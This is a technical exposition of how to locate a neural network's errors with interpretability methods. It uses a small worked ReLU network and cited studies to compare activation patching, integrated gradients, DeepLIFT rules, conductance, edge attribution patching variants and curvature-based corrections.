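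### When the answers disagree

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied one error in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Asked which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, the model answered correctly when the prompt ended in "Answer:" but chose 9.11 when the prompt used a question-and-answer format. The logit lens showed the two runs separating at layer 25 of 32, but direct contributions to the output differed most between the two runs at layer 6. Copying the attention output from the correct run into the incorrect run fixed the answer only at layer 10.

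Copying whole layers from the correct run produced gibberish. Under the equal-effect argument, completely replacing one state with the other would have reproduced the correct run's answer at any layer. This swap was incomplete because the two prompts had different formats, so their positions did not line up.

| Meaning of "the layer at fault" | Two-block example | The 9.8 and 9.11 error |
|---|---|---|
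| Replacing the whole state changes the score | The same at every depth | No complete replacement |
| Replacing what the layer adds changes the score | Block 1 | Attention at layer 10 |
| The readout separates or turns wrong | Before block 1 | Layer 25 |

Layer 10 is the best-supported candidate for repairing this error, but the evidence is narrow. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the trials used a setting that removes randomness from the model's answers, so they essentially repeated one calculation. Of the five number pairs tested, only two produced the error, and the repair worked on one of them.

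Readouts and interventions also give conflicting results in models that answer questions about images. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, used the logit lens on three such models and found that the right answer led at some middle layer in 68% to 91% of the models' errors on yes-or-no questions. Patching the middle layers corrected the output in none of 50 pairs for one model, none of 44 for another, and at most 1 of 50 for the third. Zhang concludes that the signal in the middle layers is not causally active.

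The patching experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. Each patch covered only one position and used values from a donor question that the model answered correctly and whose true answer was the opposite. If the model wrongly answers "no" to the original question, the donor's answer is also "no". Even replacing the complete state would reproduce that "no", so it could never correct the error.

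Deleting layers also does not always confirm what a readout suggests. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) traced 73 clips that a model identified correctly from the sound but wrongly from a caption. In 58.9% of them, the wrong concept had become dominant within the first fifth of the layers. In a separate test on 40 clips, bypassing the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, but bypassing any single later layer lowered it by at most 10. An error can therefore become readable at a particular depth even if no single layer there is essential to the model's answers.

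### Assigning errors to the encoder or the head

A coarser way to locate an error is to ask whether the classifier represented the image badly or misclassified a good representation. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) asked this about ResNet18, an image network, in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. They divided the network into an encoder, which turns an image into 512 numbers, and a head, a single linear layer that turns those numbers into scores for ten classes.

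They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, as the standard of comparison. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the caption, such as "An image of a truck", whose representation is most similar to the image's. The procedure had four steps:

1. Learn a linear map, plus a constant, from ResNet18's 512 numbers to CLIP's own representation of the same images.
2. Keep only the misclassified images that CLIP labels correctly when it receives them directly.
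3. Run each image through ResNet18's encoder, apply the map, and let CLIP choose a caption from the result.
4. If CLIP now chooses the wrong class, assign the error to the encoder. If it still chooses the right class, assign the error to the head.

ResNet18 misclassified 163 of the 5,000 test images, and CLIP labelled 145 of them correctly. The procedure assigned 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. For one ship image, CLIP classified the mapped encoding as a frog, so the procedure assigned the error to the encoder. For another, CLIP classified the mapped encoding as a ship but ResNet18's head output "dog", so the procedure assigned the error to the head.

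Hu and colleagues tested the procedure by damaging the network, randomising a few of its weights. When the damage was spread throughout the encoder, the procedure attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When the damage was in the head, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. The procedure can therefore identify whether gross damage is in the encoder or the head.

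The procedure did less well at finding a particular layer. When only the third residual block, which belongs to the encoder, was damaged, the procedure assigned 3,064 errors to the head and 1,183 to the encoder. Moving the division so that this block counted as part of the head changed the totals to 3,809 for the head and 438 for the encoder. The head's total rose as expected, but the head had the majority of errors under both divisions.

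These assignments are consistent with the equal-effect argument because the two concern different questions. ResNet18's head is linear, so the total for the encoder's output is always the exact difference in score between x and x′. Replacing that output with the encoding of a correctly classified image would repair all 145 errors, including the 84 that the procedure assigned to the head.

The procedure in effect compares two heads on the same encoding. For a given image, CLIP's choice among the captions depends on a linear function of the mapped encoding, and the map is linear apart from a constant. A "head error" is therefore an image that a different linear classifier gets right from the same 512 numbers. That classifier might misclassify other images that the original head gets right, so the 84 images do not show that replacing the head would improve the network. An "encoder error" could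 also come from the map, which reproduced only 78.6% of the variance in CLIP's representations on the test images.

The same procedure gave a much clearer result for images altered to cause misclassification. Under an attack that reduced ResNet18's accuracy to zero, the procedure assigned 93.27% of the errors to the encoder. The alteration usually changed the encoding so much that both the original head and CLIP's captions gave the wrong class, whereas for most natural errors the right class could still be read from the encoding.

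## Repairs that use the whole change instead of one gradient

In the worked network, v2 switches off between x and x′, so the gradient at either input fails to give u3 its true effect of 1.0. The usual repairs replace the gradient at one point with a slope computed over the whole change from x to x′. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many points between the two inputs, and DeepLIFT divides each unit's change in output by its change in input.

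### Averaging the gradient along a line

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to score input features. To apply it to a hidden layer, we draw a straight line from the layer's activations on the contrast input, h(x′), to its activations on the failing input, h(x). A number α marks the position on the line, with 0 at h(x′) and 1 at h(x). At each point, we feed the blended activations into the rest of the network and take the gradient of the wrong-class score. The unit's score is its activation difference times the average of these gradients:

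score of unit j = (h_j(x) − h_j(x′)) × average over α of ∂f_c/∂h_j at h(x′) + α(h(x) − h(x′))

In the first layer of the worked network, with x′ = (1, 1), the line runs from (1, 0, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.4, 0). Unit v1 is active along the whole line, so u1 and u2 keep their gradient of 2 and their scores of 0.4 and 0.8. The pre-activation of v2 falls linearly from 0.5 to −0.5, crossing zero halfway. The gradient for u3 is therefore −10 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is −5, so the score for u3 is −0.2 × −5 = 1.0. The layer total is now 2.2, which equals the true rise in the wrong-class score.

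For any network, the unit scores sum exactly to the change in the wrong-class score, f_c(x) − f_c(x′). When α increases by a tiny amount dα, each activation changes by its full difference times dα, and the wrong-class score changes by the sum of these small changes, each multiplied by the current gradient. Adding up all the steps from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the whole change in the score. Adding them up for a single unit gives its activation difference times its average gradient, which is that unit's score.

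The average gradient also works for max-pooling. In the earlier example, a stays at 3 while b falls from 5 on x′ to 0 on x, so the maximum falls from 5 to 3. Along the line from x′ to x, b is larger than a for the first 40% of the way, so its average gradient is 0.4. Its score is −5 × 0.4 = −2, which is the whole change in the maximum. With the gradient at x, both units scored zero.

### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

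DeepLIFT also requires the contributions of a set of units to add up to the change in the output, but it needs no intermediate points. Shrikumar and colleagues call this condition summation-to-delta. They replace each slope with a multiplier, which is a unit's contribution divided by the change in its activation. Multipliers combine along paths the same way slopes do in backpropagation, so a single backward pass covers the whole network.

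For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in pre-activation. From x′ to x, the pre-activation of v2 falls by 1.0 and its output falls by 0.5, so its multiplier is 0.5, whereas its slope is 0 at x and 1 at x′. Multiplying along the path from u3 gives 5 × 0.5 × (−2) = −5, and u3 scores 1.0. Unit v1 is active on both inputs, so its multiplier is 1, and u1 and u2 again score 0.4 and 0.8.

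Rescale agrees with integrated gradients if only one layer of ReLUs lies between the scored units and a linear output. Each ReLU's pre-activation then changes at a constant rate along the line, so the ReLU's average slope is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, which is the Rescale multiplier. With more layers in between, a later pre-activation can change at an uneven rate, and the two methods can give different scores.

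An example from the 2016 paper shows the rule where the gradient at the input fails completely. Two inputs, x1 and x2, are 0 on the reference and −1 on the input being explained. A ReLU in the middle outputs 2 on the reference and is inactive on the input, and the network's output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Both gradients at the input are zero. Shrikumar and colleagues assign one third of the fall of 0.4 to x1 and two thirds to x2. One network that fits these numbers is

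y = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 2), output = 0.2·y + 0.1

The pre-activation of y falls by 3, from 2 to −1, while its output falls by 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. The score of x1 is −1 × 1 × 2/3 × 0.2 = −0.133. The score of x2 is twice that, −0.267, because its weight is twice as large. The gradients at the reference would give −0.2 and −0.4, which overstate the fall by half.

With these weights, restoring x1 alone to 0 leaves the output at 0.1, so it recovers 0. Restoring x2 alone raises the output to 0.3, so it recovers 0.2. The Rescale scores for x1 and x2 are 0.133 and 0.267. When scores sum to the whole change, each is a share of a joint effect, and it equals the effect of patching that unit alone only if the units don't interact. The units in the worked network don't interact, because u3 is the only input to v2 and v1 never switches off.

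The Rescale rule also removes sudden jumps in the scores. For example, a ReLU with a bias of −10 and a reference input of 0 has a gradient of 0 at an input of 9.9, so the gradient-weighted difference is 0. At 10.1 the gradient is 1 and the gradient-weighted difference is 10.1, although the output has risen by only 0.1. Rescale gives 0 at the first input and 0.1 at the second. The rule divides by the change in pre-activation, which is unstable when that change is close to zero, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient in that case.

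### RevealCancel and contributions that cancel

Rescale still misses contributions that cancel inside one unit. In the heart-attack example, ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2), the output stays at 0 when both inputs rise from 0 to 1, so Rescale and integrated gradients give both inputs a score of zero.

DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, splits the incoming change into its positive and negative parts. It measures each part's effect when added first and when added after the other, then averages the two. Here the positive part is 0.9 and the negative part is −1. Adding the positive part first raises the output from 0 to 0.9, but adding it second has no effect, so it contributes 0.45. Adding the negative part first has no effect, but adding it second lowers the output by 0.9, so it contributes −0.45. The scores still sum to zero, but they now show that the two parts have opposing effects.

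RevealCancel also helps with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). If i1 = 3 and i2 = 1, with a reference of 0 for both, the output is 1. Rescale and integrated gradients assign all of it to i2, while RevealCancel gives each input 0.5. It only separates positive from negative changes, though, so it does not try every order in which individual units could change.

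Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules in 2017 on a handwritten-digit classifier. They scored the pixels and erased up to 20% of them to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel worked best, and using Rescale on some layers instead made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input. They took this as a sign that flat and discontinuous slopes, which integrated gradients is meant to correct for, were uncommon on this data.

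On simulated DNA, a different combination worked best, with RevealCancel on the fully connected layer and Rescale on the convolutional layers. One task required a network to recognise when two patterns occurred together. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes missed the contribution of one pattern. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it on the convolutional layers as well made the scores noisier. Shrikumar and colleagues think that a convolutional unit below its threshold may be receiving only noise, in which case Rescale correctly gives its inputs no credit.

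### Conductance follows the path from the input

The straight line between h(x′) and h(x) is not the route that the activations take when the input itself changes gradually. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced for hidden units, follows that route. It draws the line between the two inputs and, at each small step, multiplies the unit's own change by the current gradient of the output with respect to that unit. Formally, it sums over the inputs i:

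conductance of unit j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × average over α of (∂f_c/∂h_j · ∂h_j/∂x_i)

where α now marks the position on the line from x′ to x. The conductances of a layer also sum to f_c(x) − f_c(x′), provided that no connection bypasses the layer.

On the line from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.6), u3 falls from 0.2 to 0 during the first half. Unit v2 switches off a quarter of the way along, when u3 has reached 0.1. Until then, the gradient with respect to u3 is −10, so this part of the fall contributes −0.1 × −10 = 1.0. The rest of the fall contributes nothing. The conductances of the first layer are again 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0.

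The two methods can disagree when units change at different times. Let one input x rise from 0 on the contrast to 2 on the failing input, and let two hidden units be a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 1). The wrong-class score is ReLU(a − b − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 0.5. As x rises, a rises first and the score becomes positive once x passes 0.5, so most of a's rise counts toward its attribution. Unit b starts to rise only at x = 1, when the score is already positive, so all of its rise counts. On the straight line between the activations, a and b rise together and the score becomes positive after the halfway point, so half of each unit's rise counts.

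| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line between activations | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conductance | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Restoring one unit in the failing run | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Both methods account for the whole change but divide it differently, and neither matches both interventions. Conductance is the natural choice for measuring how a gradual change in the image flows through a unit. The activation-line method starts at the hidden layer and ignores how the network produced the activations there. A unit with the same activation at both ends always scores zero on the activation line, but it can have nonzero conductance if its activation rises and falls as the image changes.

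Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with simpler scores on 100 photographs, using a blank baseline instead of a similar correct image. They removed each photograph's ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and measured the drop in the predicted class's logit. These drops had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They caution that removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient, so the test favours the gradient score. They also trained small classifiers on the filters each method selected. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation, and with 20 filters it averaged 88% and 84%. Conductance was therefore better at finding filters that distinguish a class, but not at predicting the effect of removing a single filter.

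### Versions for network connections

Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections between components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which replaces EAP's single gradient with an average of gradients at several points between the two prompts. This makes KL divergence usable as a target, because its gradient has to be zero only at the unaltered end of the path.

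Accounts of EAP-IG differ on where the path runs, which affects the scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) places it between the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, a framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders, write the formula with a line between the activations. With a path between inputs, multiplying the average gradient by the full activation difference differs from conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the activation change at that step.

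| Method, first layer of the worked network | u1 | u2 | u3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at x | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gradient at x′ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Line between activations | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Conductance | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Average gradient between inputs × full difference | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

In the last row, v2 is active for only a quarter of the line between the inputs, so u3's average gradient is −2.5 and its score is 0.5. The average includes the second half of the line, where u3 stays at zero. EAP-IG with an input path therefore improves on the gradient at x in this example, but it does not guarantee that the scores sum to the change in the output.

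*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the average and the full difference but replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. The path starts at the activation on the original prompt, and each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output with the corrupted activation. This is meant to leave flat regions quickly and collect gradients where the output is changing.

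They compared the three versions on GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 connections under their definition. For each version, they kept the 2.5% of connections with the highest scores and gave the rest their values from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is 100% if the model performs as well as it did intact, and 0% if it performs as it does on the corrupted prompt. The two tasks were choosing the right name at the end of a sentence with two people in it and completing a range of years with a later year.

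| Method | Faithfulness, names | Faithfulness, years | Time, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The paper's gain of "up to 17.7%" is the percentage-point difference between EAP-GP and EAP-IG on the names task. The gain was much smaller on other tasks, such as gender stereotypes, where EAP-GP scored 92.68% and EAP-IG scored 90.76%. When the methods could keep at most 1% of the connections, plain EAP fell to 0% on some tasks, partly because it selected attention heads with no incoming connections, and a clean-up step then removed those heads. All of these results come from the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019.

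Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching on Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The sets of components that EAP-IG selected for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical. The sets that the two methods selected for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Removing the components EAP-IG selected for a task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those it selected for other tasks. These results may partly reflect the models, since whole layers can serve many tasks, but a high EAP-IG score for a large component still does not show that the component is specific to an error.

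### Flat stretches along the path

Zhang and colleagues base their case for EAP-GP on an objection to the straight path used by integrated gradients. For one connection in the names task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of that path. They argue that scores accumulated there are unreliable and that a better path should avoid these regions.

An exact average of the gradient along the activation line must include the flat stretches, where the gradient is zero, because the activation difference includes the distance covered there. In the one-unit example with the score 3 × max(h − 1, 0), h rises from 0.5 to 3. The score is flat for the first fifth of this distance and has a slope of 3 for the rest, so the average slope is 2.4. Multiplying this by the difference of 2.5 gives 6, the actual change in the score. Leaving out the flat stretch would give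 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, the same overestimate as using the gradient at h = 3.

Scores computed along a path that avoids flat regions would still sum exactly to the change in the output if each gradient were multiplied by the movement at that step. EAP-GP instead multiplies the unweighted average of the gradients by the full difference in activation, so its scores need not sum to that change. Its steps also all have the same length, and the update rule doesn't guarantee that the last one ends at the corrupted activation. The faithfulness results are evidence that this path ranks GPT-2's connections better, but they don't show that the individual scores are closer to the true effects.

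### Blended states that no input produces

The line between activations passes through combinations of values that the network may never produce. Halfway along the line in the worked network, the first layer's activations are (1.1, 0.2, 0.1). Only the input (1.1, 0.9) gives the first and last values, but it gives u2 = 0, not 0.2. The average may therefore include gradients at activations where training never shaped the network's behavior.

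Drawing the line between inputs ensures that each hidden state along it comes from some input, but the inputs between the two endpoints are unnatural. The midpoint of two photographs is a double exposure, and the midpoint of two word embeddings usually doesn't correspond to a word. A closely matched contrast input reduces the problem in both cases because the line is short. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule avoids the problem by using only activations from the two real runs. RevealCancel evaluates each ReLU at pre-activations that neither run produced, but it does not pass these values on to later layers.

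In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection about input words, writing that integrated gradients depends heavily on the baseline and the path, and can understate influence near sharp transitions. The result should depend on the baseline when the question is why x and x′ differ. But its dependence on the path is a limitation, because the total doesn't determine how to divide it, as the example with a and b shows.

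The paper's comparison does little to show how serious this is, because its method scored 4.25 to 5.10 on a measure that should not exceed 1 for a method that never gives negative weights. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, which means they put more weight on an irrelevant passage than on the passage containing the answer.

### Number of steps and cost

In practice, a computer averages the gradient at a finite number of points, so it can miss sharp transitions between them. Suppose the score rises by 1 between α = 0.45 and α = 0.47 and is flat elsewhere. The slope there is 50, but the gradients at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are all zero. In the worked network, v2 is active at two of the same five points on the activation line, so u3 scores 0.8 instead of 1.0 and the total is 2.0. The exact total is known from the two ordinary runs, so a shortfall shows that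 the calculation needs more points. This check doesn't work for EAP-IG with an input path, because its scores would not sum to the exact total even with infinitely many points.

More steps do not always improve the result. Zhang and colleagues found that EAP-GP's circuits were already faithful with four or five steps and sometimes got worse with more. They attribute this to unstable gradients near the corrupted end. Shrikumar and colleagues found that 5 and 10 intervals gave similar results for integrated gradients on digits.

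Each point along a path needs its own forward and backward pass. A path between inputs covers every hidden layer at once, but a line between activations must be repeated for each layer, so 5 points in each of 50 layers require 250 partial passes. Conductance also needs the derivative of each hidden unit with respect to the input, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their removal test to 100 images because their implementation scaled poorly. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass but requires a rule for every type of operation in the network, and the 2017 DeepLIFT paper listed max-pooling as an open problem.

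The averaging method that takes the least compute uses only the gradients at the two ends. Venhoff and colleagues chose it, citing Hanna and colleagues' finding that it performs comparably when the two prompts differ in small, specific ways. In the worked network it gives u3 the correct score, (0 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.0, but only because v2 switches off exactly halfway along the activation line. With the contrast input (1.2, 1.1), v2 switches off two thirds of the way along, and the two-gradient average gives u3 a score of 1.5, while the full average gives the correct 2.0.

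### Equivalent networks with different scores

DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Suppose two hidden activations, a and b, are both 0 on the contrast input, and a = 3 and b = 1 on the failing input. The rest of the network could compute the wrong-class score in either of two ways:

- ReLU(a − b − 1)
- ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − b)

The two versions are equal for all activations that a ReLU layer can produce, and both rise from 0 to 1. In the first version, the pre-activation rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the Rescale scores are 1.5 for a and −0.5 for b. In the second version, the multiplier is 2/3 for the inner ReLU and 1 for the outer one, so the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both versions because it depends only on the function's gradients along the line.

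This objection is weaker for hidden units than for pixels. A hidden unit's score already depends on how the network is written, since an equivalent network might not contain that unit. The later layers of a trained classifier are also fixed, so comparisons between units in one network all use the same version of those layers. The problem matters in practice when someone compares scores from before and after software rewrites a network, for example by merging layers to make it faster.

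Some rewritings of a network also change its gradient-based scores. For DNA, where exactly one of the four letters is present at each position, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the average of the four weights at each position from each of those weights and adding it to the bias. The output stays the same for every real sequence, but the multipliers and gradients change because the two versions differ on inputs that are not real sequences.

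### Randomising the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested DeepLIFT and other methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. This changes the output, so an explanation of the output should change too. For most of the methods, the map of important pixels barely changed, and of these methods only DeepLIFT passed the test.

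They trace the failures of several methods to rules that pass back only positive relevance. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and repeated multiplication pushes every starting point towards the same direction. For example, suppose each layer turns relevance (p, q) into (2p + q, p + 2q). After three layers, starting from (1, 0) for one class gives (14, 13) and starting from (0, 1) for the other gives (13, 14), so the explanations for opposite classes are almost the same.

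DeepLIFT avoids this problem because negative weights let positive and negative relevance affect each other. To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction from DeepLIFT, and the method then failed, as they had predicted. They used 200 images and networks that included VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Integrated gradients also avoids the problem because it uses ordinary gradients, whose matrices contain both positive and negative entries.

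A method that ignores the last layers could not explain why the network chose the wrong class instead of the right one. Passing the test rules out that failure, but it is little evidence that a method's attributions are accurate. For example, Rescale depends on the later weights but still assigns zero attribution to i1 in the network that computes the smaller of two numbers.

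## Estimating and correcting the error of a score

Averaging gradients along a path reduces the linearisation error by recomputing the gradient at several points. Another approach is to keep the gradient at x, estimate each score's error and correct for it. Most work on this approach concerns language models, and only some of it carries over to ReLU classifiers.

### Components that the gradient misses

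Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to choose which components to patch. A score that is too high leads only to an unnecessary forward pass, but if a score is far too low, they never patch the component. They found two common causes of these underestimates in the Pythia language models and proposed a fix for each, calling the combined method AtP*.

One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query from the current word with a key from each earlier word. Softmax turns the resulting attention scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much the head reads from each word. When one word has nearly all the weight, softmax is almost flat. Suppose two words have attention scores of 6 and 0. The first word's weight is 0.998, and the slope of this weight with respect to its score is only 0.0025. If a key from the other run lowers the first word's score to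 −2, its weight falls by 0.88, but the linear estimate is a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

AtP* recomputes the softmax and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

1. Replace a query or key with its value from the other run and recompute the attention weights.
2. Subtract the original weights from the new ones.
3. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

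Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

The same idea works for ReLU. In the worked network, we can restore u3, recompute only the second layer, and multiply the resulting change in v2 by v2's gradient. This gives u3 its correct score of 1.0 instead of 0. In a fully connected layer, each unit's change reaches each unit of the next layer through one weight, so scoring a whole layer takes only a few times as much computation as its forward pass. However, this corrects only for gate changes in the next layer, because it still uses the gradient to approximate the effect of all later layers.

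The other cause of error is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

For this case, Kramár and colleagues use a procedure called GradDrop:

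1. Block the gradient through one layer's output and recompute every component's score.
2. Repeat this for each layer in turn.
3. For each component, add up the absolute values of its scores and divide by the number of layers minus one.

GradDrop divides the sum of a component's scores by one less than the number of layers, because a component scores zero when its own layer is blocked. Suppose the component above is in the first of four layers, and its indirect effect runs only through the third. Its four scores are 0, 0.01, 1.0 and 0.01, so GradDrop gives 1.02 / 3 = 0.34. This is over three times the true effect, so GradDrop helps to find components worth patching but does not measure their effects.

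The evidence that cancellation caused the misses is limited. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop moved far up the ranking. The direct effects of two were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which suggests strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation could only have been among its indirect effects. GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer. It also helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt. They therefore recommend the full AtP* for single pairs of prompts, the setting most like one misclassified input and its contrast.

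Neither fix guarantees that the search has found every important component. As a check, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-ranked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effects that the ranking could have missed. The check relies on the components' effects being roughly additive.

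### Using the curvature of the score

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed estimating the linearisation error from the curvature of the output score, which is the rate at which the gradient changes. If patching changes a single activation by δ, the effect on the score is

true effect = gradient × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. A gradient-weighted difference has the opposite sign, because it measures how much the wrong-class score drops when we restore the contrast value. For a component with many activations, such as an attention head, the curvature is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, and the second term becomes ½δᵀHδ.

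The full Hessian would be too large to compute, but the formula only needs its product with δ:

1. Backpropagate from the output score to get the gradient, keeping a record of the calculation.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ to get a single number.
3. Backpropagate from this number to get Hδ.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ, halve the result and add it to the original estimate.

The multi-step version divides δ into equal steps, recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the estimates. If the curvature changes smoothly, doubling the number of steps cuts the bound on the remaining error to a quarter.

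The worked network shows the effect of the correction on u3. Its true effect is 1.0 whichever nonlinearity v2 uses.

| Nonlinearity of v2 | Uncorrected score of u3 | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SiLU | 0.52 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A single step can overshoot when the change is large, because the correction grows with the square of δ. In the SiLU version, v2's pre-activation rises by 1. If it rose by 8 instead, v2's output would rise by 7.68. The gradient alone estimates a rise of 2.08, and the one-step correction increases the estimate to 16.20, which is further from the true value. Using five steps gives an estimate of 7.83.

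Zhang and Wang observed both outcomes on language models. One of their tasks was the names task from the EAP-GP comparison, listed here as "indirect objects", and another was completing a fact. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
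|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |

One step reduced the error on GPT-2 but more than doubled it on Pythia-410M, where the activation changes were unusually large. Five steps improved on the uncorrected estimates in every row.

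These gains are smaller than the 72 to 90% error reduction that the paper's text reports for one step on attention heads. That range matches the paper's medians over all heads, many of which have small effects. On GPT-2's five most important heads, one step reduced the error by only 34%.

The remaining errors are also surprisingly large for some tasks. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should approach the exact patching effect as the number of points grows. But on Pythia-410M the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35, and on Gemma's factual task it was still above 40%. So some of the reported error probably comes from something other than the linear approximation.

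The correction also helps some types of component more than others. For neurons in Pythia-410M, it lowered the median error from 35.2% to 11.7% before the nonlinearity, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% after it. In these smooth models, the correction therefore does little to improve scores computed from activations after the nonlinearity, like those in the worked network.

### What the correction costs

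In the main comparison, the one-step correction takes two backward passes per head. Patching a head takes only one forward pass and has no linearisation error, so correcting heads one at a time takes more compute than measuring their effects exactly by patching. Integrated gradients with ten points per head takes even more.

Zhang and Wang also describe correcting all the heads together, with two backward passes for the whole prompt. This is much faster, but Hδ then includes the changes in every head, so each head's correction includes its interactions with the others. Suppose the score is a × b, and both a and b change from 1 to 2. Patching only a raises the score by 1, exactly as the gradient predicts, but the shared calculation adds 0.5 to this correct estimate.

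The second-order term can also show which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the uncorrected estimate and call the result the reliability score, although a lower score indicates a more reliable estimate. For u3 in the SiLU version of the worked network, the score is 0.85, which marks the estimate as unreliable. The actual error is 0.92 times the estimate, close to the score.

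One attention head in GPT-2, which detects repeated words, had a true effect of 0.765 but an uncorrected estimate of 0.174, which ranked it 27th instead of 7th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. On Pythia-410M, 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half had reliability scores above a cut-off of 0.3. But only 36% of the components above the cut-off had errors that large, so the score works better for choosing which components to patch than for deciding which to discard.

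### Why a ReLU classifier shows no curvature

Zhang and Wang's error bound assumes that the output score is twice differentiable along the whole change. The logits of a standard ReLU classifier don't meet this condition. As long as every unit keeps its on/off state, each layer computes weighted sums plus constants, so the wrong-class score is a linear function of any one layer's activations:

f_c = constant + Σ g_j · h_j

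The gradients g_j are constant until a gate changes, so the second derivatives are zero. When a gate changes, the gradient jumps and the second derivative does not exist. Gates change only at exact thresholds, so at almost every input the whole Hessian is zero, even if a gate is close to changing, and the one-step correction adds nothing.

The reliability score fails for the same reason. In the earlier variant of the worked network, where u3 also feeds v1 with a weight of 0.1, u3 scores −0.04 but has a true effect of 0.96. Its reliability score is 0, the best possible value. In the original network, u3's estimate is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Zhang and Wang treat such cases as infinitely unreliable. This would flag u3, but it would also flag every unit whose activation doesn't change, and the correction would still be zero.

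Taking several steps can reduce the error, but only because each step recomputes the gradient. Taking five steps is the same as averaging the gradient over five points, which gave u3 a score of 0.8 earlier. Doubling the number of steps only halves the bound on the error.

The argument also covers max-pooling, average pooling, convolutions and batch normalisation with fixed statistics, so it applies to trained classifiers such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Explaining a probability instead of a logit adds curvature from the final softmax, but that curvature doesn't reveal gate changes. Near the failing input, u3 affects neither logit, so any function of the logits has zero gradient and zero curvature with respect to u3.

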